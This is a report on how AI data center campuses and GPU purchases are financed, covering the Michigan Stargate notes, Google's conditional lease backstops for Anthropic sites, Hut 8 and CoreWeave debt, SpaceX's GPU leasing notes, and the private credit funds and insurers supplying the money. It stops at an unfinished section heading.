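Related Digital, the data center arm of the property developer Related Companies, is building a 974-megawatt campus in Saline Township, in southeastern Michigan, with a budget of $16 billion. The campus is part of Stargate, the building program that Oracle runs with OpenAI (Oracle, 2026). Epoch AI puts the typical cost of everything except hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt, so the budget would cover the site and buildings but almost certainly not the chips.

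The owner is an SPV called RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC. According to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, the SPV belongs to a joint venture of Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone, and it sold $14 billion of notes due in 2045 at 7.5% interest. Pimco bought $10 billion of the notes, other investors bought the rest, and the owners put in about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Oladimeji (2026) in *Oracle Lands Financing for Michigan Data Center Project*. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* describes months of negotiations with investors that put the project's future in doubt.

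KBRA (2026), a smaller rival of the three big rating agencies, rated the notes BBB, one step above River Bend's rating. An Oracle subsidiary has taken all four buildings on triple-net leases, and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. The subsidiary will maintain everything, including the structure of the buildings, and KBRA expects no service-level promises that could reduce the rent. Oracle needs the landlord's written consent to transfer the leases to an outside company, but not to an affiliate.

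Rent begins on fixed dates, and Oracle cannot cancel the lease if a building is late. Related Digital's contractor is due to finish the buildings in stages between December 2026 and January 2028. The budget includes a reserve of about 12.4% for overruns, and Related Companies provides a limited guarantee during construction. KBRA still calls construction risk elevated because equipment and labor are scarce.

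KBRA's average coverage ratio is only 1.14, so rent could fall by about 12% before it failed to cover the debt payments. KBRA accepts such a thin margin because so little can change the rent and because the notes do not depend on a renewal. If the owner repays the $14 billion in 17 equal yearly payments, it pays about $1.48 billion a year. At coverage of 1.14, rent would be about $1.69 billion, which leaves the owners roughly $200 million a year on their $2 billion. In 2045 they would also own the campus free of debt, and much of their profit depends on what it is worth then.

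Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle. This protects the noteholders from OpenAI's troubles as long as Oracle stays sound, and KBRA says it could downgrade the notes if Oracle's credit weakened. Oracle was also the one hyperscaler without large cash reserves, and investors seem to have taken this into account. River Bend's bond, sold in the same few weeks, had a lower rating than Michigan's but paid 6.192%, about 1.3 percentage points less. The Michigan bond's longer maturity and larger size may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Investors probably value Google's promise more than Oracle's.

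### What Google promises, and what it gets

Anthropic has no credit rating, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, and lenders have little history to judge it by. In July 2026, it signed 20-year leases with TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, for a campus of about 401 megawatts at Hawesville, Kentucky. CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic* puts TeraWulf's expected revenue at about $19 billion, or $950 million a year.

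TeraWulf told the Kentucky Public Service Commission that the buildings and permanent site works would cost $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion (*TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*). That is low for 401 megawatts by Epoch AI's figures, so it may leave out some equipment. Rent on this scale would repay the construction cost several times over if Anthropic paid it for 20 years. Lenders are unsure that it will, and in November Google agreed to backstop the leases. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said the support improved the company's ability to raise long-term debt, according to CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project*.

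The support has conditions. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from the version that TeraWulf filed with the American securities regulator. For the first six years, Google cannot withdraw from a lease while the Google chips installed in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. These chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs and Anthropic uses. If Anthropic filled the halls with another company's chips, Google could leave earlier.

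Google first used this kind of rule in August 2025 at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack is the tenant and Anthropic is Fluidstack's customer. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) contains the contract between Google, Fluidstack and the landlord, a TeraWulf subsidiary.

1. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent, the landlord notifies Google, which has 30 days to verify the default and choose what to do.
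2. Google can take over the lease. It pays the overdue rent and becomes the tenant.
3. Google can instead let the landlord end the lease and pay a termination fee into an account agreed with the lenders. This choice is open only if the default comes after the first six years, or if the equipment installed could draw less than half the agreed power.
4. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can pay the rent and postpone the choice while the landlord pursues Fluidstack for the money.

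Under the half-power test, Google must take over a hall only when it is at least half full of working equipment, which is when Google would be most likely to want it. Lenders who need help with an emptier hall get a fee instead. The fee is capped, and the cap declines on a schedule that TeraWulf left blank in the public copy. If Google takes over the lease, it gains a right to end it early, on terms that are also blank.

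So the backstop is much weaker than a promise to pay ten years of rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) adds that the support starts only when the lease does, so lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. The $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest. Moody's and Fitch rated it Ba2 and BB, in the upper part of the junk range, yet investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025).

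Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack* reports that Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) equal to about 14% of TeraWulf in return for its support at Lake Mariner. If Google ever pays the termination fee, it also gets a stake in the landlord equal to the fee divided by the cost of the development. For example, a $1 billion fee on a $4 billion site would give Google a 25% stake. For the Nexus campus in Texas, Quartz (2026) reports that Google expects a stake of about 20% in the data center and power project, and that it limited its support to the minimum that lenders required.

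CNA's report on the Kentucky backstop mentions no such grant of shares, but Google gains from that deal in other ways. It owns part of Anthropic, sells more computing equipment when Anthropic has somewhere to put it, and would have a claim on a powered site if Anthropic failed.

TeraWulf's second *Form of Recognition Agreement*, dated six weeks after Lake Mariner's and covering a site at Abernathy, Texas, gives Google better terms. It adds a 90-day search for a replacement tenant before Google has to choose, and it discounts the rent if Google takes over. The landlord and the tenant at Abernathy are both Fluidstack companies on paper, and the same person signed for each. TeraWulf later held 50.1% of the venture, but in July 2026 it agreed to sell that stake to investors led by Fluidstack. Once the sale closes, Google will be the only company backing the rent that isn't tied to the tenant.

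Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt with conditional support from Google across five sites for Anthropic, which total 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Google has not had to lend any of the money.

### What a direct hyperscaler tenant is worth

Hut 8 sold two bonds about six weeks apart in the spring of 2026, one for River Bend and one for Beacon Point in Texas. At River Bend, Google guarantees the rent of an unrated tenant. At Beacon Point, Clifford Chance says, an investment-grade hyperscaler rents the space directly. Hut 8 has not named the hyperscaler. Rallies' *Hut 8 Secures $3.25 B 6.192% Bond and $9.8 B Beacon Point* puts the lease's value at $9.8 billion. The two bonds have similar structures, so they come close to a controlled comparison of the two arrangements. The table also includes two other bonds for scale.

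| Campus | Tenant | Support for the rent | Notes | Rating | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point | unnamed hyperscaler | tenant's own credit | $4.25 billion, due 2042 | Baa2 | 6.129% |
| River Bend | Fluidstack | Google | $3.25 billion, due 2042 | BBB− | 6.192% |
| Michigan | Oracle subsidiary | Oracle | $14 billion, due 2045 | BBB | 7.5% |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Google, capped and conditional | $3.2 billion | Ba2 / BB | 7.75% |

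The two Hut 8 bonds' interest rates differ by only 0.06 percentage points, but Treasury yields rose between the sales. Investors price these bonds by their spread, the extra interest over Treasuries. Barchart's *Hut 8 Closes $4.25 Billion of Investment-Grade Senior Secured Notes*, which carries Hut 8's announcement, gives Beacon Point a spread of 1.65 percentage points, 0.2 points less than River Bend's. On $4.25 billion, the smaller spread saves about $8.5 million in interest over a full year before repayments begin.

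Clifford Chance says the gap is consistent with investors rewarding the stronger lease but doesn't prove it. The ratings don't show whether the lease explains the gap, because Moody's rated one bond while S&P and Fitch rated the other. The bonds also differed in timing and in their protections during construction. Beacon Point was Hut 8's second bond of this type, and investors may have charged less because they had seen one before. If any of these explanations is partly right, a direct hyperscaler tenant is worth less than 0.2 points.

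How fully the hyperscaler commits itself matters more. Fluidstack is the tenant and Google the backer at both River Bend and Lake Mariner, but the Lake Mariner debt costs about 1.6 percentage points more. Google's backing at River Bend covers all of Fluidstack's lease and related pass-through obligations, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Data Center*. The initial lease there is also five years longer. The Lake Mariner debt was sold six months earlier and was the first of its kind, so some of the difference may reflect its novelty.

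River Bend's financing leaves its developer, Hut 8, with little to lose. The bond covered 95% of the project's cost, a record for this kind of debt according to Milbank (2026). It also returned about $184 million that Hut 8 had already put in, according to Chowdhry's *Hut 8* (2026). The cost works out at about $3.4 billion, which leaves roughly $170 million for the owner to cover. Hut 8 had earlier planned to borrow 85% from banks, then raised the figure to 90%, according to New Project Media's *Hut 8 modifies project finance terms for River Bend project*.

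The noteholders cannot claim against Hut 8 if the project fails, so they depend on the rent, which rises by 3% a year according to Rallies. If the $7 billion total includes those increases, yearly rent starts at about $376 million and ends near $570 million. Repaying the bond in equal yearly amounts over the lease would cost about $339 million a year, so the rent would start at only about 1.1 times the bond payment and rise every year.

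### Change of law and orders to stop

Lenders have said little in public about how a compute cap would affect these leases. Clifford Chance's list of important terms covers prolonged force majeure and cuts in grid power but not a change in the law. In its announcement on the Michigan notes, KBRA warns of a downgrade if condemnation, a government's compulsory purchase of property, reduces the income behind them. It does not mention a law that would let Related Digital keep the buildings but limit what Oracle could do there.

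People outside these deals cannot say with confidence whether a government order would let a tenant stop paying, because the leases for Michigan, River Bend, Beacon Point and Hawesville do not appear to be public. TeraWulf's two contracts with Google list the Fluidstack leases as attachments, but the attachments are blank in the public copies. Hut 8 sold the River Bend notes privately to large institutions, so the offering documents did not go to the general public either.

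The published terms suggest that a partial limit on compute would not release tenants from their rent. KBRA describes Oracle's rights to end its leases or reduce its rent as limited, and a triple-net tenant normally pays the cost of complying with new laws. American courts can release a tenant when an unforeseen event destroys the whole purpose of a lease, but they apply the rule narrowly. After Prohibition began in 1920, they often released tenants whose leases allowed only a saloon, but usually required those who could run another business on the premises to keep paying rent. A campus that could no longer host large training runs could still run trained models, so its tenant would resemble the second group and would probably have to keep paying.

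An order to shut the site completely would give the tenant a much better argument, unless its lease rules that argument out. The order might also count as force majeure. Even then, Clifford Chance's preferred lease would require a fee that covered the outstanding debt, but that lease is a model for negotiators, and signed leases may be more generous to tenants.

Google's contracts are clearer because their main text is public. Google has to act if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or stops paying, with no exception for a default caused by a new law. In the first six years, whether Google must take over the lease or can pay the capped fee instead would depend on the half-power test, which counts equipment that could draw power, whether or not it is running. Google would therefore have to take over the lease if a law made Fluidstack switch chips off, but could pay the fee if the law made Fluidstack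 remove most of them.

A larger gap for lenders is that the Lake Mariner contract also ends, with no termination fee from Google, if the lease ends on its own terms without a payment default or insolvency. If one of the blank attachments lets Fluidstack cancel after a government order, lenders could lose the lease and Google's support at the same time.

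## Loans secured on AI chips

The long bonds at Hyperion and in Michigan pay for buildings but not for the chips inside them. The chips cost about twice as much as the buildings and lose their value much sooner, so lenders finance them separately, with shorter loans secured on both the chips and a customer's contract. Since 2023, lenders have committed more than $100 billion in such loans for just three users: CoreWeave (a neocloud), Anthropic and SpaceX.

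### How a chip loan works

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind that Nvidia designs. A cloud company signs a contract to rent chips to a customer for several years, creates an SPV to own the chips, and transfers the contract to the SPV. Lenders agree to lend up to a maximum sum, which the SPV draws in stages as the equipment arrives (a delayed draw term loan). The SPV uses the customer's rent to pay for power, space and staff, then to pay the lenders, and passes whatever is left to the cloud company. If the SPV stops paying the lenders, they can take the chips and the rent.

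Suppose the chips cost $1 billion and lenders advance $900 million at 7% interest. Repaying the loan in equal amounts takes about $220 million a year over five years, or $85 million a year over 20 years, as with a building. If the customer pays $460 million a year and running costs are $175 million, the SPV has $285 million left, or 1.3 times the five-year loan payment. The cloud company receives the $65 million left after that payment. The running costs are based on CoreWeave (2026), whose adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were 62% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

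How much lenders advance depends on who the customer is. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's filings, describes one loan that covers 90% of the cost for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% for the next, reportedly OpenAI's. In the example, the cloud company would have to find $250 million with a 75% advance, instead of $100 million with 90%. Some customers pay part of the rent upfront, which helps to buy chips but leaves less to collect later. Where the terms are public, the lenders count only the part of the contract that the customer still owes.

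The customer does not guarantee the loan. Under the contracts CoreWeave has filed, the customer owes rent only if CoreWeave delivers working computers, and Cape Fear Advisors lists delay first among the ways a deal can fail. Oracle's landlord in Michigan has better protection because its rent starts on fixed dates.

### CoreWeave's loans from 2023 to 2026

CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and later switched its Nvidia GPUs to AI. In 2023, the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone led a $2.3 billion loan to the company, secured on its chips, according to Reuters. Both joined Carlyle, BlackRock and others in lending it $7.5 billion in 2024. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led a $2.6 billion loan, which CoreWeave used to buy equipment for OpenAI.

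The loan of March 2026 was larger, at $8.5 billion, and much cheaper. Moody's rated it A3 and DBRS, a smaller agency, rated it A (low). CoreWeave calls these the first investment-grade ratings for a loan secured on this kind of hardware and a customer contract. Blackstone's credit and insurance arm was the anchor lender. CoreWeave could draw about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment was running steadily, and the loan falls due in March 2032. The loan is rated higher than CoreWeave itself, whose rating is junk, because the customer is Meta. The Meta contracts backing the loan are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

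Those figures give a rough coverage ratio of 1.2, close to the 1.14 that KBRA calculated for the Michigan campus. If Meta pays the $19 billion evenly over five years and running costs take the same share of revenue as in the rest of CoreWeave's business, about $2.36 billion a year is left. Repaying the full $8.5 billion over five years at 5.9%, the rate on the fixed part of the loan, takes about $2.01 billion a year. The true ratio may be higher, because $19 billion is a minimum and a dedicated Meta site may cost less to run than CoreWeave's average site.

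CoreWeave raised three more chip loans in 2026. The table's last column shows the interest each lender charges above a benchmark rate for short-term dollar loans, which is SOFR for the first three rows.

| Loan | Amount | Customers behind it | Rating | Interest above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 / A (low) | 2.25 points |
| May | $3.1 billion | two large companies below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.50 points |
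| August | $2.6 billion | a mix of AI, financial and technology companies | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.50 points |
| December | $4.35 billion | Meta | investment grade | 3.00 points |

(The March figure is for the floating-rate part of the loan.)

The March and May loans come close to a controlled comparison, because CoreWeave arranged them seven weeks apart, through the same two lead banks, to pay for similar equipment. The May announcement (CoreWeave, 2026) describes that loan's two customers as large but not investment grade. Lenders charged 2.25 points more on the May loan, or $22.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. The customers' credit probably explains most of that gap. Some of it may reflect new investors, since the May loan was the first that CoreWeave sold through a public syndication (a sale to many investors, who can then trade the loan).

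These SPVs are less separate from CoreWeave than the structure suggests. Some of the loans are recourse, meaning lenders can also claim against the parent company. At the end of September, CoreWeave had $41.6 billion of recourse debt and $5.2 billion of non-recourse debt, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). The March loan is non-recourse apart from limited guarantees, and about $4.6 billion of it was outstanding at that date, according to tradingcenter.it's *Meta e CoreWeave, in preparazione un prestito da 4,5 miliardi secondo Bloomberg* (2026). Since that loan makes up nearly all the non-recourse debt, most of the other chip lenders must have some claim on CoreWeave itself. If a customer behind one of their loans stopped paying, the loss would reach the rest of the company.

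### Chips for Anthropic and SpaceX

The two largest chip deals of 2026 do not use a neocloud as an intermediary. One is a vehicle of roughly $35 billion, led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, that buys Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, provides a backstop. At Epoch AI's typical hardware price, $35 billion would equip a little under 1.2 gigawatts. That sum is more than twice the $15.2 billion of building debt that Google supports at Anthropic's sites, roughly the ratio to expect when hardware costs twice as much as everything else.

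Broadcom's backstop serves the same purpose as Google's promises to Anthropic's landlords, but Broadcom makes money from selling these chips. If demand for computing fell so far that Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom's sales would probably be falling too, and the chips would be hard to rent to anyone else. TPUs also have fewer possible users than Nvidia's GPUs, because most AI companies write their software for Nvidia's chips. Google would be the obvious company to take the chips, though it might not pay much for them in a slump.

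Nvidia has made a comparable promise to CoreWeave, agreeing to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* The agreement runs through April 2032, a month after the March loan falls due. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October that he was "optimistic" that CoreWeave would not need this help. By late November, investors were paying record prices to insure Nvidia's own debt, and S&P had put Nvidia's rating under observation, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*.

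SpaceX is building AI data centers on the ground and wants Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for them. On October 26, 2026, it announced the outline of a deal that it called the largest committed GPU financing ever, according to *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026). An affiliate of Apollo would buy the chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, whose payments toward principal would total about $40 billion. On November 20, Apollo and Goldman Sachs said they had priced about $44 billion of notes for the deal, after increasing the offering to meet investor demand, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*. BlackRock, Goldman's asset management arm and accounts advised by KKR made anchor commitments.

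Saturn Funding Trust sells the securities and passes the proceeds to another entity, which buys the GPUs and leases them to SpaceX. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report, puts the trust's planned issue at $40.2 billion, including $27.2 billion of Class A notes and $2.4 billion of Class B notes. The rest of the $44 billion in the title may come from the later increase or from another part of the package. Moody's gave preliminary ratings of A3 to Class A and Baa1, one step lower, to Class B. KBRA's preliminary rating was A−.

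At the price Foxconn's chairman gave for Vera Rubin hardware, $40 billion would equip about 1.2 gigawatts. None of the hardware had arrived when the notes went on sale. The leases start when the chips arrive, in the first half of 2027, so the noteholders bear a delivery risk like the one in CoreWeave's loans. KBRA does not expect the debt to appear on SpaceX's balance sheet, but SpaceX will have to record its lease obligations once the leases begin. Outsiders will therefore be able to see SpaceX's obligations more easily than Meta's at Hyperion, where most of the likely rent may not be recorded until Meta renews its lease.

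CoreWeave's lenders need CoreWeave to keep the machines working and Meta to keep paying for them. Saturn's investors depend only on SpaceX, which is both the tenant and the company that will run the chips. But if SpaceX stops paying, they have no richer customer to fall back on and are left with the value of two- or three-year-old GPUs.

### When the contract ends before the loan

Until August 2026, the customer contracts behind CoreWeave's delayed draw loans ran at least as long as the debt. The August loan lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the equipment to other customers, subject to conditions in the credit agreement. The company takes the loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of GPUs, but lenders charged one percentage point more than in May for the same two credit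 ratings.

In the example above, the SPV would still owe $397 million after three years, 44% of what it borrowed. Selling the chips would repay the lenders only if the chips sold for at least about 40% of their original price. Otherwise the SPV would need a second contract, at the market rent for three-year-old chips at that time.

A small fall in rent can leave the SPV unable to pay its loan, because its power and space costs stay the same whatever the customer pays. After those costs, rent of $460 million covers the loan payment 1.3 times. If rent fell by more than 14%, to below about $395 million, the SPV could no longer make the payment. If it fell by 30%, the SPV would have $147 million to meet a payment of $220 million, and over the last two years of the loan the lenders would be short by about $145 million.

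A 30% fall is plausible. Nvidia releases faster chips every year or two, and when a new chip does the same work with less electricity, the old one rents for less. Rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) fell substantially between 2023 and 2025 as supply caught up with demand. KBRA's rating factors for this kind of debt therefore include the hardware's competitiveness, re-leasing, residual value and how easily another operator could take over.

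In autumn 2026, however, rents for older chips were rising. CoreWeave said that rents for its Hopper chips and the still older Ampere generation rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, added that it could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers. The company has an interest in advertising this, but a rise is plausible in a year when so many companies were short of computing power. By November, the renewal risk a lender took in August would have looked better, but the contracts behind that loan end around 2029, and rents that rise this quickly can also fall quickly.

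Some lenders hedge against falling rents by lending against longer customer contracts, which makes them dependent on a few companies. Meta has agreed to spend $35 billion with CoreWeave through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion, by The Daily Upside's count. CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, was $132.5 billion at the end of September, all of it dependent on CoreWeave delivering on time. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that about two-thirds of an earlier backlog came from investment-grade customers such as Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Caterpillar. The remaining third, more than $30 billion, would come from companies with weaker credit ratings or none.

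If OpenAI ran into difficulty, CoreWeave could lose the surplus from the 2025 loan before the lenders lost anything. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the loan names OpenAI in its cash trap, a clause that keeps spare cash inside an SPV when something goes wrong. Carlyle, which lent to CoreWeave in 2024, has warned other private lenders to set limits on their exposure to AI computing before they lend much more, and compared the risk to their earlier crowding into software companies.

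### CoreWeave's bonds in autumn 2026

CoreWeave also borrows without pledging particular chips. In April and June 2026 it sold bonds due in 2031 and 2032 that paid 9.75% and 9.625%. Protos reports that by October 13, some of its bonds had fallen so far in price that a new buyer would earn about 15% a year. By the next day, the 2032 bonds had dropped from 100 cents on the dollar to 75.

The cost of insuring the debt rose too. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly premium and is compensated if the borrower defaults. On October 15, the premium for five-year cover on CoreWeave peaked at more than 11.4% of the insured sum, and the bond due in 2031 yielded 15.78%. A pricing specialist at S&P Global said 10% is the usual sign of stress.

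The pressure eased little after that. The 2032 bond yielded more than 16% on November 6 (Owen, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, 2026). On November 25, the 2031 bond fell to about 74 cents and yielded 17.91%. Insurance cost 13.14% a year, compared with 3.56% for Oracle (*KI-Schulden*, 2026). *AI债务风险骤升* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese report, cites a different data provider that recorded 15.34% that day, after the largest daily rise on record. By December 1, the 2031 bond's yield had fallen to 16.57%.

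News reports turned the premium of November 25 into a 68% chance of default within five years. A standard approximation gives nearly the same answer:

probability = 1 − e^(−5*s* / (1 − *R*))

*s* is the yearly premium and *R* is the share of their money that bondholders would recover after a default. With *s* at 13.14% and the usual assumption that *R* is 40%, the implied probability of default is about 67%. An *R* of 20% would lower it to 56%. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of these swaps also charge extra for taking on risk, and few of the swaps are traded. In the same week, bettors on the prediction site Polymarket put CoreWeave's chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

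In the third quarter, CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million covered about a quarter of its $846 million in interest. Operating income is calculated after deducting depreciation on its chips. Before that deduction, its adjusted earnings were $2.26 billion, 2.7 times the interest. CoreWeave also has to use those earnings to repay principal and eventually replace the chips. Whether the earnings are enough depends on how long the chips keep earning rent, which nobody will know for several years.

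CoreWeave's more immediate problem is cash. It spent $23.6 billion on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion. It also had $4.4 billion of debt due by the end of the year and $6.2 billion due in 2027. dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) gives the company's forecast of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest for the fourth quarter alone. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out selling more unsecured bonds through 2027 at these yields. Intrator expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance within three months, and said that advance payments and partners like Nvidia should cover most of the spending in 2027.

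CoreWeave's chip loans were trading near their full value on November 25, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*, when the company's bonds hit record lows. A week later CoreWeave closed the $4.35 billion loan for GPUs that Meta will use at Dalton, Georgia. The banks first offered interest of 3.25 points above benchmark, according to NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta*, and cut it to 3 points after investors ordered more than $10 billion of the loan. They sold it at 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), so the SPV will owe about $54 million more than it received. The loan's interest is 0.75 points higher than that of the March loan, or about $33 million a year once CoreWeave has drawn it all, while the yield on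 CoreWeave's bonds had risen by seven or eight points.

The order of payment explains most of this. If rent in the example falls by 10%, the chip lenders still receive their $220 million, but the surplus passed to the parent company drops from $65 million to under $20 million, and the parent has to pay its bondholders out of that. CoreWeave's bondholders therefore bear the early losses on every SPV. The chip lenders are paid first, and on the loans with Meta the money comes from a much richer customer. But they still need somebody to run the equipment. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and stopped running it, Meta would have grounds to stop paying, and the lenders would have to bring in another operator mid-contract.

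### Why chip lending depends on demand continuing

A landlord with a 15-year lease can ignore the market for years, provided the tenant stays solvent, but chip owners and their lenders cannot. If an owner replaces the chips every five years, a campus needs four sets over a 20-year lease. At today's typical price, those would cost $120 billion per gigawatt, compared with $14 billion for the site and buildings. Each set needs a new loan, and lenders will want to see a new customer contract before they make it.

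Core Scientific, CoreWeave's partner at Dalton, is developing data centers in five states and has rented all of them to CoreWeave under a 12-year contract worth about $10 billion. The loan for Meta's GPUs lasts six years, so about halfway through the lease CoreWeave will have to fill the same halls with newer chips, find a customer for them, and borrow again. If it cannot, Core Scientific will have an empty building and a tenant that owes it six more years of rent. A landlord that rents to a neocloud therefore also depends on the next round of chip lending, however long the lease.

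Forecasters disagree about how many of these companies will get that far. The research firm Gartner predicted in October that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently, because it expects data center costs through 2030 to be more than twice the revenue from AI. Chip lenders could still do reasonably well if a stronger company took over the contracts and kept the machines running.

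A government can also cut off demand, or the supply of chips that lenders would finance. The Business Times reports that new American restrictions on access to chips put billions of dollars of loans tied to Chinese companies on hold in November 2026. CNBC linked part of that month's rise in American borrowing costs to political obstacles facing data centers. Lenders reacted to both within weeks, well before anyone had defaulted.

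The same short terms limit how much a chip lender could lose under any later rule. On the five-year schedule above, lenders recover more than half their money within three years and all of it within five, as long as the customer keeps paying. Those who lent against Meta's GPUs in March 2026 are exposed to changes in the law until 2032 and can then decide whether to lend again, while holders of the Michigan notes will still be exposed in 2045.

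## Whose money it is: private credit funds, insurers, pension funds and sovereign funds

Apollo, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Pimco arranged or bought much of the debt behind AI campuses and chips, but most of the money belongs to their clients. These clients are pension funds, life insurers, university endowments and individuals. The firms' funds also borrow from banks. A few governments invest through sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment companies. These funds have mostly bought stakes in data center businesses instead of lending to them, so they would lose money before the lenders did.

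### How a private credit fund works

A private credit fund raises money from investors and lends it on terms it negotiates directly with each borrower. Its manager chooses the loans and has a legal duty to act in the investors' interests. A pension fund might promise $100 million, which the manager draws in stages as it finds borrowers. The manager collects the interest, pays any banks that have lent to the fund, deducts its fees and passes on the rest. Investors in a traditional fund cannot leave until its term ends, which suits loans that are hard to sell quickly.

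Zou (2026), in *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers*, puts the private credit market at $158 billion worldwide in 2010. The *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, puts it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024. It grew as rules introduced after the 2008 crisis made risky loans more expensive for banks to hold and low interest rates sent investors looking for higher returns. Zou's review of the research suggests that the average fund's fees consume most of the extra return that remains after allowing for risk.

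These totals cover loans to medium-sized companies. The Hyperion notes and the SpaceX chip notes are far bigger and have investment-grade ratings, so they mostly fall outside the definition, although some people in the industry use a wider one that includes them. The official figures on who supplies private credit are therefore only a rough guide to who holds AI debt. The Financial Stability Board has collected the main ones:

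| Who supplies the money | Size | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, mainly in the US | about 13% of assets, from almost nothing a decade earlier | Bank for International Settlements |
| Insurers and pension funds, euro area | 43% of investors in private debt funds (households are 2%) | European authorities |
| Life insurers, North America | about 10% of their investments | S&P, using a proxy |
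| Insurers, most countries | under 5% of their assets | international insurance supervisors |
| Banks | $220 billion to $500 billion of loans and credit lines to funds | regulators (low figure), commercial data (high figure) |

Banks lend to the funds in two main ways. One is a short-term loan against money investors have promised but not yet paid, which lets the manager lend before collecting the cash. The other is a longer loan against the fund's portfolio. The bank lends only part of the portfolio's value, and in one common structure the fund's investors absorb the first 30% to 40% of losses.

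The largest American banks' credit lines to private credit vehicles grew from about $8 billion in 2013 to $95 billion in late 2024, of which the funds had drawn $56 billion, according to Federal Reserve data that Zou reports. But where regulators can separate out this lending, it is less than 0.5% of the banks' total assets, so banks could lose a lot of it without failing.

Staff at the Bank of England tested a wider shock, in which American share prices fell 45% over six quarters and the interest premium on corporate debt rose by 3.5 percentage points. In the test, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, British banks had already withstood stress tests at least as severe.

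### Life insurers and the managers who own them

Life insurers are natural buyers of long AI bonds because they sell annuities, which pay customers an income for decades. They can hold a bond that matures in 2045 and do not mind much if it is hard to sell. The Bank of England reports that most AI debt has had terms of more than ten years and has paid for buildings. Fewer of these investors want the shorter loans needed to finance chips.

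Some fund managers have bought insurers. Apollo owns Athene, one of the largest American sellers of annuities, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. The Financial Stability Board reports that insurers backed by private equity firms control nearly $900 billion of insurance liabilities in the United States, up from $67 billion in 2012, and sold 35% of new annuities there in 2023. When a customer buys a $100,000 annuity from such a company, the insurer's parent can invest the money in loans it arranged and earn fees on them.

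This gives the manager a steady supply of money but also creates a conflict of interest. By the end of 2024, structured securities (bonds backed by pools of loans or other assets) made up about 27% of these insurers' portfolios, compared with 12% at other large insurers. In some cases the parent managed the securities itself. Regulators also find these securities hard to value because they rarely trade.

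An annuity customer's income does not fall when one of the loans goes bad. The insurer's owners take the loss, and if it exhausts their capital, state guarantee schemes cover customers up to a limit. A commentary in Social Europe, an opinion site, points out that healthy insurers fund these schemes, so the schemes would struggle if many insurers failed together. That is a fair worry about an industry-wide crash, but less of one for a loss confined to AI sites, as the arithmetic below suggests.

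### How much of private credit has gone to AI

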